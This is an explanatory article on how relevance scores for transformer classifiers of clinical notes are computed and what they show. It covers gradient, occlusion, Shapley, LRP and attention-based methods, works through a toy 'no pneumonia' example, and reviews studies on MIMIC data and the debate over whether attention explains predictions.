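# Token relevance scores for transformer classifiers of clinical text: what they measure and what they cannot show

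## What does a transformer do with a clinical note, and what is a relevance score?

A clinical text classifier is a program that labels notes written by doctors or nurses with information such as diagnosis codes for the hospital's bill, the risk that the patient will die before discharge, or the likely length of the stay. Many current classifiers are transformers, the same family of neural networks used in chatbots. Nobody can work out the reasons for a transformer's prediction by reading its millions of numerical weights, so researchers use attribution methods. These give each word, number and punctuation mark in a note a relevance score, which is a number for its part in one prediction. Software usually shows the scores as colours over the text. How much a reader can learn from them depends on how the transformer processes the words to reach its prediction.

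### The notes and their labels

Much of the published research uses MIMIC, a series of databases of de-identified records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 49,785 hospital admissions of 38,597 adults treated in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. The patient died in hospital in 11.5% of the admissions, and the median hospital stay was 6.9 days. The successor, MIMIC-IV, covers admissions from 2008 to 2019, according to *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC-IV*. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) released its text collection as *MIMIC-IV-Note*, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries (the long narratives written at the end of a hospital stay) and 2,321,355 radiology reports.

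The labels come from the same records. Dates of death and discharge give mortality and length of stay, and human coders have assigned each admission its codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). These administrative labels contain errors. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) estimated that coders had under-assigned the most frequent MIMIC-III codes by up to 35%, so when a classifier predicts a code that the coders did not assign, that code may still be correct for the patient.

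Clinical notes are messy text. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, found that the average MIMIC-III discharge summary had 1,485 tokens after cleaning and 15.9 codes out of 8,921 in use. They also reported misspellings, non-standard abbreviations and irrelevant text. Clinicians write in terse fragments, and radiology reports often either deny a finding or never mention it, according to Irany and Akwafuo (2026) in *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification*. Much of the remaining text is template. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, give "All other systems reviewed and are negative." as a typical sentence. They had a language model compare 2.9 million note sentences with the summaries that clinicians later wrote of the same admissions, and it marked 63.5% as unrelated to anything in the summary.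 That figure is rough, because the model agreed only moderately with two clinicians on a sample. De-identification also changes the text. In MIMIC-IV, three underscores replace each name or date, and a classifier processes those too.

### From four words to a logit

Given the sentence "No evidence of pneumonia", the model first splits it into tokens, the units it works on. Each token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. BERT, the Google model that set the pattern for most clinical classifiers, has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). The tokeniser splits any word outside the vocabulary into pieces. If "pneumonia" were missing, it might produce "pneu", "mon" and "ia". An attribution method would then return three scores for one word, and someone would need to choose a rule for merging them. Such splitting is common in medical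 text. *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) reports that the average MIMIC-III note has 1,500 words but about 2,000 tokens.

The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. To compute this input embedding, it looks up one vector each for the token, its position and its text segment, and adds them. Apart from the effect of position, the vector for "pneumonia" at this stage is the same whether the sentence affirms or denies the disease.

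Self-attention changes that. In the scheme that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, the model multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j and divides by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. (Without the division, long vectors would give very large products, and training would stall.) The softmax function turns the results into positive attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. For all positions at once:

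Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Suppose the weights for the position of "pneumonia" are 0.45 on "No", 0.15 on "evidence", 0.05 on "of" and 0.35 on "pneumonia" itself. Nearly half of the weighted average then comes from the negation. The model multiplies this average by another matrix, adds the result to the vector already at that position, and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The smaller BERT repeats these steps in twelve layers, each with twelve sets of attention weights, or heads.

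From the second layer on, the vectors being averaged are themselves averages. The vector at the fourth word is now a contextual embedding, which holds information from other positions as well as its own. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that drawing attention as lines between words is therefore misleading, because the lines connect "mixtures of multiple words". How much mixing occurs has to be measured, but the possibility matters here because the final vector at "pneumonia" may hold information about the denial, and the one at "No" may hold information about the disease.

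That last point holds for encoders such as BERT, where each position can use information from every other position. Decoders, the type behind GPT and most chatbots, block attention to later positions. In a decoder, the vector at "No" contains no information from the later word "pneumonia", and only the last position can use information from the whole note.

The classifier now has one vector per token and must produce one number per label, the logit, which is the raw output before conversion to a probability. Classifiers compute the logit from these vectors in several ways.

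BERT places a special classification token in front of every text, and a small output layer computes the logit from that token's final vector alone. Decoders use the last token in the same way, as Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. A word can therefore affect the prediction only through attention into that one position.

A classifier can average the final vectors h₁ to hₙ and apply a weight vector w and an offset b, so that the logit is b + w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Apart from b, the logit is exactly the sum of one term per position, w·hᵢ/n, called a position score. Because hᵢ is a contextual embedding, this score includes information that attention has brought from other positions, so it does not isolate the contribution of the word at position i. On general English, the choice between the mean and the classification token makes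 little difference. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports 80.78 for the mean and 79.80 for the classification token on a test of sentence similarity, using models trained to classify sentence pairs.

**Label-wise attention.** Mullenbach and colleagues wanted a separate summary of the note for each code, because the text relevant to a fracture is rarely relevant to diabetes. Each code, or label, has its own learned vector u. The softmax of the products u·hₙ gives attention weights aₙ over the note, and the weighted average v = Σ aₙhₙ represents the note for that label. The logit is β·v + b, where β and b are also specific to the label. Mullenbach and colleagues built this on a convolutional network, an older design that combines only neighbouring words. Huang and colleagues used a variant of this attention on top of a transformer.

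The choice of pooling matters more for ICD coding. When Huang and colleagues predicted the full set of MIMIC-III codes from classification tokens, BERT reached a micro-F1 of 40.9 (a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false codes). LAAT, an older recurrent network with label-wise attention, had reached 57.5. The two systems also differ in other ways, so pooling cannot explain the whole gap. But the gap shrinks from 16.6 points to 6.1 (65.4 against 71.5) when only the 50 most common codes are predicted, which fits the explanation that one vector cannot hold enough information for thousands of labels.

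BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and clinical notes can be longer. Cutting the notes off at 512 words lowered LAAT's score from 57.5 to 47.3, so Huang and colleagues split each note into segments, run the transformer on each separately and join the resulting vectors. A note of 2,000 tokens needs at least four segments, and the contextual embeddings in each segment contain no information from the others. If "pneumonia" is in one segment and "ruled out" is in the next, nothing combines them until the label-wise attention at the end, which can only average their vectors.

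The last step converts the logit z into a probability. When each label gets its own yes or no, the model uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When a model has two competing outputs, the same function applies, with z as the difference between their logits. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98. Relevance scores for the same note can therefore look different depending on whether they refer to the logit or the probability.

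### Where the weights come from

Training happens in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. By repeatedly filling gaps like the one in "No evidence of ___", the model learns which words tend to appear together, but it learns nothing yet about any diagnosis code.

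The second stage fits the model to the labels. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, including those that govern attention. It takes less computation to freeze the pretrained model, treat its contextual embeddings as fixed inputs and train only a classifier on top. Partial fine-tuning falls between the two. Irany and Akwafuo, for example, kept more than 94% of GPT-2's weights fixed and trained the last layer and the output. The choice affects any explanation of the model. If the encoder is frozen, pretraining alone determines how it combines information from different words, and only the classifier learns anything specific to the label "pneumonia". Averaging the embeddings also suits a frozen encoder better than using the classification token does, because Devlin and colleagues warn that this token's vector is not a meaningful summary of the text before fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues average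 in both their frozen and their fine-tuned versions.

The encoders in use in 2025 and 2026 include GatorTron, an earlier model pretrained on clinical text, and two descendants of ModernBERT, *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) and *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025). ModernBERT is a redesigned BERT that takes up to 8,192 tokens, enough to fit most notes whole. Sounack, Davis and colleagues used 20 clinical datasets to avoid depending on a single hospital, but by the token counts in their own table, MIMIC still supplies about 97% of the clinical text. Decoders now compete with these encoders. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) compares Llama-based models with BERT and GatorTron. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), the decoder DeepSeek-R1 beat ModernBERT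 by 0.56 to 0.49 (macro-F1) at triage from short, abbreviated ambulance notes.

### Three questions about a highlighted note

Suppose a classifier gives "No evidence of pneumonia" a low logit for pneumonia. An attribution method, based on gradients or the effect of deleting words, then colours "No" strongly and "pneumonia" faintly. A reader may want to know which words the model used, which words in the text support the label, or what a clinician would reason from. The same colours can be a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to another.

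*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights would mark the predictions to trust, but none of the highlights would show how the model made its predictions. Because any explanation simplifies,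 Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than declare methods faithful or unfaithful.

Support for the label is a relation between the note and the code, so researchers can study it without a model. Experts mark evidence spans, the stretches of text that justify a code, and researchers measure plausibility as the overlap between highlights and spans. The result depends on how many spans the experts marked. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, had medical professionals annotate 150 MIMIC-IV notes and obtained 35.9 spans per note for 14.8 codes. MDACE, an earlier collection on MIMIC-III, has 14.1 spans per note for 11.6 codes. It often marks only one mention per code, so a highlight on a second, equally good mention would count as an error.

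Some labels have no supporting text in the note. The extraction system in *From Documents to Spans* (2026) located supporting text for 78.2% of code assignments in MIMIC-IV and reported none for 20.6%. A classifier may still predict such a code from words that tend to accompany it, and an attribution method will still score every token. Support is less clearly defined for mortality and length of stay, because a note written early in a stay can contain signs of the outcome but no statement of it.

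A clinician would reason from different information, which may not be in the text that the model received. For the code "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", a simple word-counting classifier in the study by Mullenbach and colleagues picked out a passage that includes the words "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". A physician rated the passage highly informative. "Ef" is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and a cardiologist would look for its value. The value is missing because the researchers deleted every token that contained no letters before training, so none of their models could have used it.

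## How are relevance scores computed from gradients and from removed words?

Most studies of ICD coding have used the classifier's attention weights as relevance scores, as Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) note in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. Other methods compute the scores from the logit, either by tracing gradients back through the network to the words or by removing words and measuring how the output changes.

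*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes these methods by five choices. The value function defines what counts as the absence of a word. The reference, or baseline, is the input to which the note is compared, and the path leads from that input to the note. The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the note go through the model. The conservation rule specifies which quantity stays constant on the way back through the network. The paper concludes that no method is free of such assumptions.

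A toy classifier, small enough to work through by hand, shows how much depends on them. Let n be 1 when "no" is in the text and 0 when it is not, let p do the same for "pneumonia", and let the logit for pneumonia be

f(n, p) = 3p − 4np

The text to explain is "no pneumonia", which has a logit of −1. The logit is 0 for an empty text, 0 for "no" alone, and 3 for "pneumonia" alone. Having both words present therefore adds −4 to the sum of their separate effects, and the methods differ mainly in how they divide this −4.

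### Gradients

A gradient is a slope: how fast the logit rises when one input rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes the slopes for all inputs in a single backward pass. To take slopes in the toy, let n and p vary smoothly between 0 and 1, much as one can scale an embedding down towards zero. Then

∂f/∂p = 3 − 4n and ∂f/∂n = −4p

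With both words fully present, the slopes are −1 for "pneumonia" and −4 for "no".

In a transformer, each token has several hundred slopes, one for each number in its input embedding. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products, so token i gets the score Σ_d xᵢ_d · ∂f/∂xᵢ_d, where xᵢ_d is the d-th number in its embedding. Both inputs in the toy example are 1, so the scores are again −1 and −4. Each score estimates how much the logit would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero while its slopes stayed constant.

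A function's slope usually changes with its input. Sarpong and Commey give the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Gradient times input would therefore give this input a score of 0.034, although it accounts for the whole output. Similarly, when a classifier's output has levelled off, a word that contributed much to that output may get a score near zero.

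The method takes little compute. It needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of the note's length, though each pass takes longer on a longer note. An ICD classifier needs a separate backward pass for each code to be explained, or about 16 for the average MIMIC-III discharge summary.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with the levelling-off by averaging the slope over a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and α marks how far along it a point lies:

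IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With the empty text as the toy model's baseline, n and p both equal α at a fraction α of the way to the full text. The slope for "pneumonia" is 3 − 4α, which falls from +3 to −1 and averages +1. The slope for "no" is −4α, which averages −2. "Pneumonia" now has a positive score because, for the first three quarters of the path, n is too small to reverse the word's effect.

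These two scores add up to −1, which is the logit of the note minus the logit of the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the total change in f along a path is the sum of many small changes, and each small change splits into one part per input. The gradient-times-input scores add up to −5, which does not correspond to any quantity in the toy example.

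Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points. In Sundararajan and colleagues' version, a single step reproduces gradient times input. In the toy example, two steps give "pneumonia" 0 and "no" −3, and twenty give 0.9 and −2.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. The toy example would fail that check at twenty steps, because its scores sum to −1.2 and f(x) − f(x′) is −1. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens.

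Any path from the baseline to the note gives complete scores, but different paths divide the total differently among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line, arguing that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results don't determine which baseline to choose.

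### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, needs no gradients. It removes one word, runs the model again and records the difference:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Removing "pneumonia" changes the toy model's logit from −1 to 0, so its score is −1. Removing "no" changes the logit from −1 to 3, so its score is −4. These scores match gradient times input only because the toy model is linear in each word separately, which a transformer is not. Occlusion takes 1,001 forward passes for a note of 1,000 tokens, and 6,001 for one at the 6,000-token limit that Edin and colleagues set. But each pass returns the logits for all codes, so one round of occlusion gives scores for every code.

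LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes words in random groups. It makes many thinned-out copies of the note, runs each through the classifier, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. If zᵢ is 1 when a copy contains word i and 0 when it does not, LIME looks for the weights φ that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ)² + a penalty for complexity

Here π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the fitted φᵢ are the scores.

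The toy has only four possible copies. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best formula is 1 + 1·p − 2·n, so "pneumonia" gets +1. This formula is wrong by 1 on every copy, because no sum of separate word weights can reproduce the toy. If the empty copy counts for almost nothing because it hardly resembles the original, the weights on p and n approach −1 and −4, the occlusion scores. The weight for "pneumonia" changes sign when the empty copy counts one fifth as much as each of the others, and few readers of a highlighted note would know that this setting exists.

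Each copy requires one forward pass, and a long note needs many copies. Edin and colleagues report that LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method, took about 45 minutes for a single note on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, their 61 test notes would take nearly two days for one trained classifier. They ran these two methods, and occlusion, on only one of the fifty classifiers they had trained.

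### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. For a note, the players are the words. Imagine adding them to an empty text in random order and recording how much each one changes the logit when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. With d words, and v(S) for the model's output when only the words in S are present, the formula is

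φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of words that leave out i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before i.

The two words in the toy example can be added in two orders. If "pneumonia" comes first, it adds 3, and "no" then adds −4. If "no" comes first, it adds 0, and "pneumonia" then adds −1. The averages are +1 for "pneumonia" and −2 for "no". They satisfy completeness because the changes in each order add up to the full difference in output between the empty text and the note.

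Integrated gradients gave the same numbers as Shapley values, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half the output to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

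Exact Shapley values are out of reach for a clinical note. A text of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. One can sample random orders instead, at about 1,000 forward passes per order. SHAP, the framework that brought Shapley values into wide use in machine learning, also offers KernelSHAP, which is the LIME regression without the penalty and with a particular weight for a copy that keeps k of the d words:

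π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. The weight is infinite for the empty copy and the full note, so the fitted formula has to match both exactly, which gives completeness. If KernelSHAP could use every possible copy, it would return the exact Shapley values. The weights are symmetrical, so copies with a single word left count as much as copies with a single word missing. A classifier trained on discharge summaries has never processed a one-word summary, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that inputs so unlike the training data would distort the scores.

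### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the logit as a fixed amount of relevance and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. At each layer a rule divides the relevance among the inputs, and the total is meant to stay the same. Where a unit j adds up weighted inputs, zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put in:

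Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢ · Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Attention does not fit this rule, since it multiplies computed quantities by each other and applies a softmax. To get around this, *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that relevance flows back only through the value vectors. If n were an attention weight in the toy example, "pneumonia" would receive the entire −1 and "no" would receive nothing.

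*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for the missing steps. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance. When a softmax turns raw attention scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ, the rule is Rᵢ(raw) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ). This rule loses some relevance to a constant term, because a softmax returns equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. When a function has one input and one output, all the relevance passes to the input. The calculation takes about as much compute as one backward pass, far less than removing words.

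In the toy model, the logit of −1 is the sum of two terms, 3p = 3 and −4np = −4. The proportional rule assigns 3 to the first term and −4 to the second. Splitting the −4 equally between "no" and "pneumonia" gives "pneumonia" a score of 3 − 2 = +1 and "no" a score of −2, the same as their Shapley values.

But the same function can also be written as p(3 − 4n). The last step then multiplies p, which is 1, by the bracket, which is −1. Each factor gets half of the relevance, so "pneumonia" gets −0.5. Within the bracket, "no" gets −2 and the constant 3 gets +1.5. Both forms of the function give the same output for any given text, but the relevance of "pneumonia" has changed sign.

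*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 to prove that AttnLRP scores can depend on the order of multiplication. Multiplying from the left gives the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying from the right gives 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by the full 24. The paper reports the same dependence in small attention networks without a softmax. An ordinary transformer's architecture fixes the order of operations, so AttnLRP scores are repeatable, but they depend partly on how the network is written and not only on what it computes. The paper also found that the older rule, which treats attention weights as constants, gave scores closer to those from occlusion on two film-review tasks.

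Implementations vary too. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers passed no relevance through the feed-forward networks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions ignore the encoding of word positions and so break the rule that total relevance must stay the same.

### Why the sign of "pneumonia" changes

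None of these calculations contains a mistake. They answer different questions about the same two words.

| Method | Question | "pneumonia" | "no" | Passes for 1,000 tokens and one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | What would the logit lose if this word faded out and the present slope never changed? | −1 | −4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | How much of the change comes through this word if all words fade in together? | +1 | −2 | 20 to 300 or more of each |
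| Occlusion | How does the logit of the finished note differ from that of the note without this word? | −1 | −4 | 1,001 forward |
| LIME | What weight does this word get in the linear formula that best imitates the model on thinned-out copies? | −1 to +1 | −4 to −2 | 1 forward per copy |
| Shapley values | How much does this word add on average if words arrive in random order? | +1 | −2 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forward if exact; 1 per copy with KernelSHAP |
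| AttnLRP | How much of the logit reaches this word under fixed rules of division? | +1 or −0.5 | −2 | 1 forward, about 1 backward |

The negative scores for "pneumonia" measure the word's effect in a text that already contains "no", where adding it moves the logit from 0 to −1. The positive scores also include cases where "no" is absent or faint, and there "pneumonia" raises the logit. To find out how this prediction would change without the word, a reader needs the occlusion score. Leemann and colleagues note that people can read other scores in the same way, as the amount the output would fall if the word were removed. Under that reading, the Shapley value of +1 means that removing "pneumonia" should lower the logit by 1, but removing it raises the logit by 1.

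### What stands in for a missing word

So far an absent word has simply been a zero. A transformer has no such natural zero, and someone has to choose a substitute.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for text. No real token has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. For translation, they keep the markers at the start and end of the sentence and set only the rest to zero. Edin and colleagues also keep these markers but replace everything between them with the mask token, which hides words during pretraining. Another candidate is padding, the filler that makes the notes in a batch equally long. Models normally block attention to padding, so for occlusion or Shapley values, replacing a word with it works much like deleting the word.

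The choice of baseline can change the scores. Blocked padding has no effect on the toy's logit, so the Shapley values stay at +1 and −2, as they do with zeros. A mask token can affect the logit, because the model learned in pretraining that some word belongs there. Suppose it acts like half a "no" and half a "pneumonia". Two masks in a row then have a logit of 0.5, and integrated gradients from that baseline gives "pneumonia" 0 and "no" −1.5. If the baseline is the word "no" on its own, "pneumonia" gets −1 and "no" gets 0. Each set of scores satisfies completeness relative to its own baseline.

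Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. For a rare diagnosis, an empty note may have a strongly negative logit, and the scores then add up to the difference between the note's logit and that value. Other methods average over many baselines drawn from the training data, and so compare the note with other patients' notes. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and an average baseline can give most features scores of opposite sign. They do not regard this as a defect in the method, as long as researchers report the baseline and do not present the scores as the only correct ones.

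One can also fill the gap with words that are likely in the context. Suppose that in a hospital's notes, the gap in "___ pneumonia" is filled by "no" 80% of the time and otherwise by a word that leaves the logit at 3. The expected logit after replacement is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, and the occlusion score of "no" shrinks from −4 to −0.8. Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Deletion can produce texts unlike anything in the training data, while likely replacements shrink the score of any word that the context makes predictable, even if the classifier depends on it.

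### From embedding numbers and word pieces to words

Gradient methods return one value per embedding number, and software must combine a token's hundreds of values into one score. Adding them preserves the sign and completeness. Edin and colleagues instead take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. If two embedding numbers of "pneumonia" contribute +3 and −4, their sum is −1 but their norm is 5. The norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that raises the logit from one that lowers it.

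Some studies combine scores across patients. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) applied integrated gradients to a recurrent network that used medical concepts extracted from notes. For each concept, they summed the scores over embedding dimensions, time points and a sample of 5,000 hospital stays, then multiplied the total by a factor that favours rare concepts. By their formula, the factor for a concept found in 50 stays is 6.6 times as large as for one found in 2,500. Terms such as "chemotherapy" and "dialysis procedure" ranked highest. The ranking reflects this weighting as well as the network, and the weighted scores no longer add up to a difference between outputs.

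Word pieces raise a similar problem, because a word's score depends on how the scores of its pieces are combined. If "pneu", "mon" and "ia" score 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the word gets 0.6 by adding them, 0.2 by averaging them and 0.5 by taking the largest. Adding preserves completeness, while averaging makes long, rare medical words look less relevant. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the unit they scored, how they grouped it, and any clipping or rescaling before display.

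Adding up the scores of the pieces does not recover the score of the unsplit word. Suppose the toy model detects the disease only when all three pieces are present. The Shapley value of each piece is then 0, so the total for "pneumonia" falls from +1 to 0, while "no" goes from −2 to −1. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same result. The model's outputs for "no pneumonia" and "pneumonia" are unchanged, but the scores differ because the −4 is now divided among four tokens instead of two.

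With occlusion, removing any one of the word's three pieces changes the logit from −1 to 0, so each piece scores −1 and the scores sum to −3. Removing the whole word gives the correct score of −1. Scoring whole words also takes about 500 fewer forward passes on the average MIMIC-III note, which has roughly 500 more tokens than words.

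## Do attention weights show which words decided?

Attention weights are easier to obtain than gradients or occlusion scores because the classifier already computes them when making a prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a large weight shows that a word decided the prediction.

### Why attention looked like an explanation

Mullenbach and colleagues designed label-wise attention partly to provide explanations. They argued that a tool suggesting codes to hospital staff should also show the text behind each code. Each code has its own attention weights, so their model can extract the passage with the largest weight for that code. They had a physician rate such passages. The model was also more accurate than a convolutional network without attention, with a micro-F1 of 0.54 against 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

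A sensible extracted passage is weak evidence that attention weights explain a model's decision, because very different models can produce sensible passages. For the code "Aneurysm of other visceral artery", the passage extracted using attention mentions a "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm", which looks like the right evidence. A word-counting classifier with no attention and a micro-F1 of only 0.27 led to the same passage.

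The formula for the logit reveals another difficulty. Putting the weighted average v = Σ aₙhₙ into β·v + b gives

logit = b + Σₙ aₙ (β·hₙ)

Each position score is the attention weight aₙ, which is always positive, times β·hₙ, which can have either sign. Suppose the position of "pneumonia" in "No evidence of pneumonia" has a weight of 0.8. If its contextual embedding reflects the negation, β·hₙ might be −3, and the position lowers the logit by 2.4. A map of attention weights would colour the word just as strongly in a note that affirms the disease, if the weight were the same. A position where β·hₙ is zero adds nothing to the logit, however large its weight.

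Clinical papers still use attention in this way. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to grade patients' risk before surgery, using the records of 24,491 patients at a hospital in Taiwan. To find which phrases mattered, they averaged the last layer's attention weights over all heads and ranked the phrases by the weight they received from the final output token. For one patient in the third of five risk classes, the top phrases included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old".

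Chen and colleagues write that these maps confirm that the model's focus on terms mirrors clinical reasoning. They also report high weights on administrative words and call the analysis exploratory. "Exploratory" fits the evidence better, because in the attention analysis they did not remove any phrase to see whether the predicted class changed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that attention maps can suggest hypotheses about a model, which researchers then have to check by disabling parts of it.

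### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention on about ten language tasks, two of which used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. In one, the classifier predicted whether a summary carried the code for diabetes. In the other, all patients had anaemia, and the classifier distinguished the acute form from the chronic one. The summaries averaged 1,858 tokens in the diabetes task and 2,188 in the anaemia task. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

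Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should rank words much as gradients and leave-one-out do. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For summaries that the model classified as diabetic, τ averaged 0.38 with both gradients and leave-one-out, so attention put about 69% of word pairs in the same order as each method, where chance would give 50%. For anaemia, τ was between 0.42 and 0.44. When they replaced the model's LSTM with a layer that processes each word alone, τ with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. They suspected that the LSTM had lowered the agreement because it can mix information from all words into each position before attention assigns the weights.

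These correlations cover every word in the summary, including hundreds that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may agree well with gradients and leave-one-out scores on the few top-scoring words, which are the ones a reader of a highlighted note would notice. They also do not treat either measure as ground truth.

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, most of the attention could move from "waste" to "was" with no real change in the prediction. Such alternatives were easy to find on most tasks, but not on the diabetes task when the model had predicted diabetes. In those cases, shuffling the weights changed the output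 considerably, and the search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Jain and Wallace think a few words almost determine that label, so the prediction falls when attention moves away from them. When the model had predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their effect on the decision. To measure a vector's effect, they erased it by setting its weight to zero, scaled the other weights up to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again. They used product reviews, film reviews and questions from a web forum, but no clinical text. In recurrent models with attention over whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random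 one. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision.

They then erased vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. Ranking the vectors by gradient instead often changed the decision after fewer erasures. In each of the 16 models that mixed context into the vectors, this happened at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Recurrent models with attention over words often changed their decision only after a large share of the vectors had been erased. Convolutional models, which mix in only neighbouring words, changed their decisions much earlier. In models with no mixing, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

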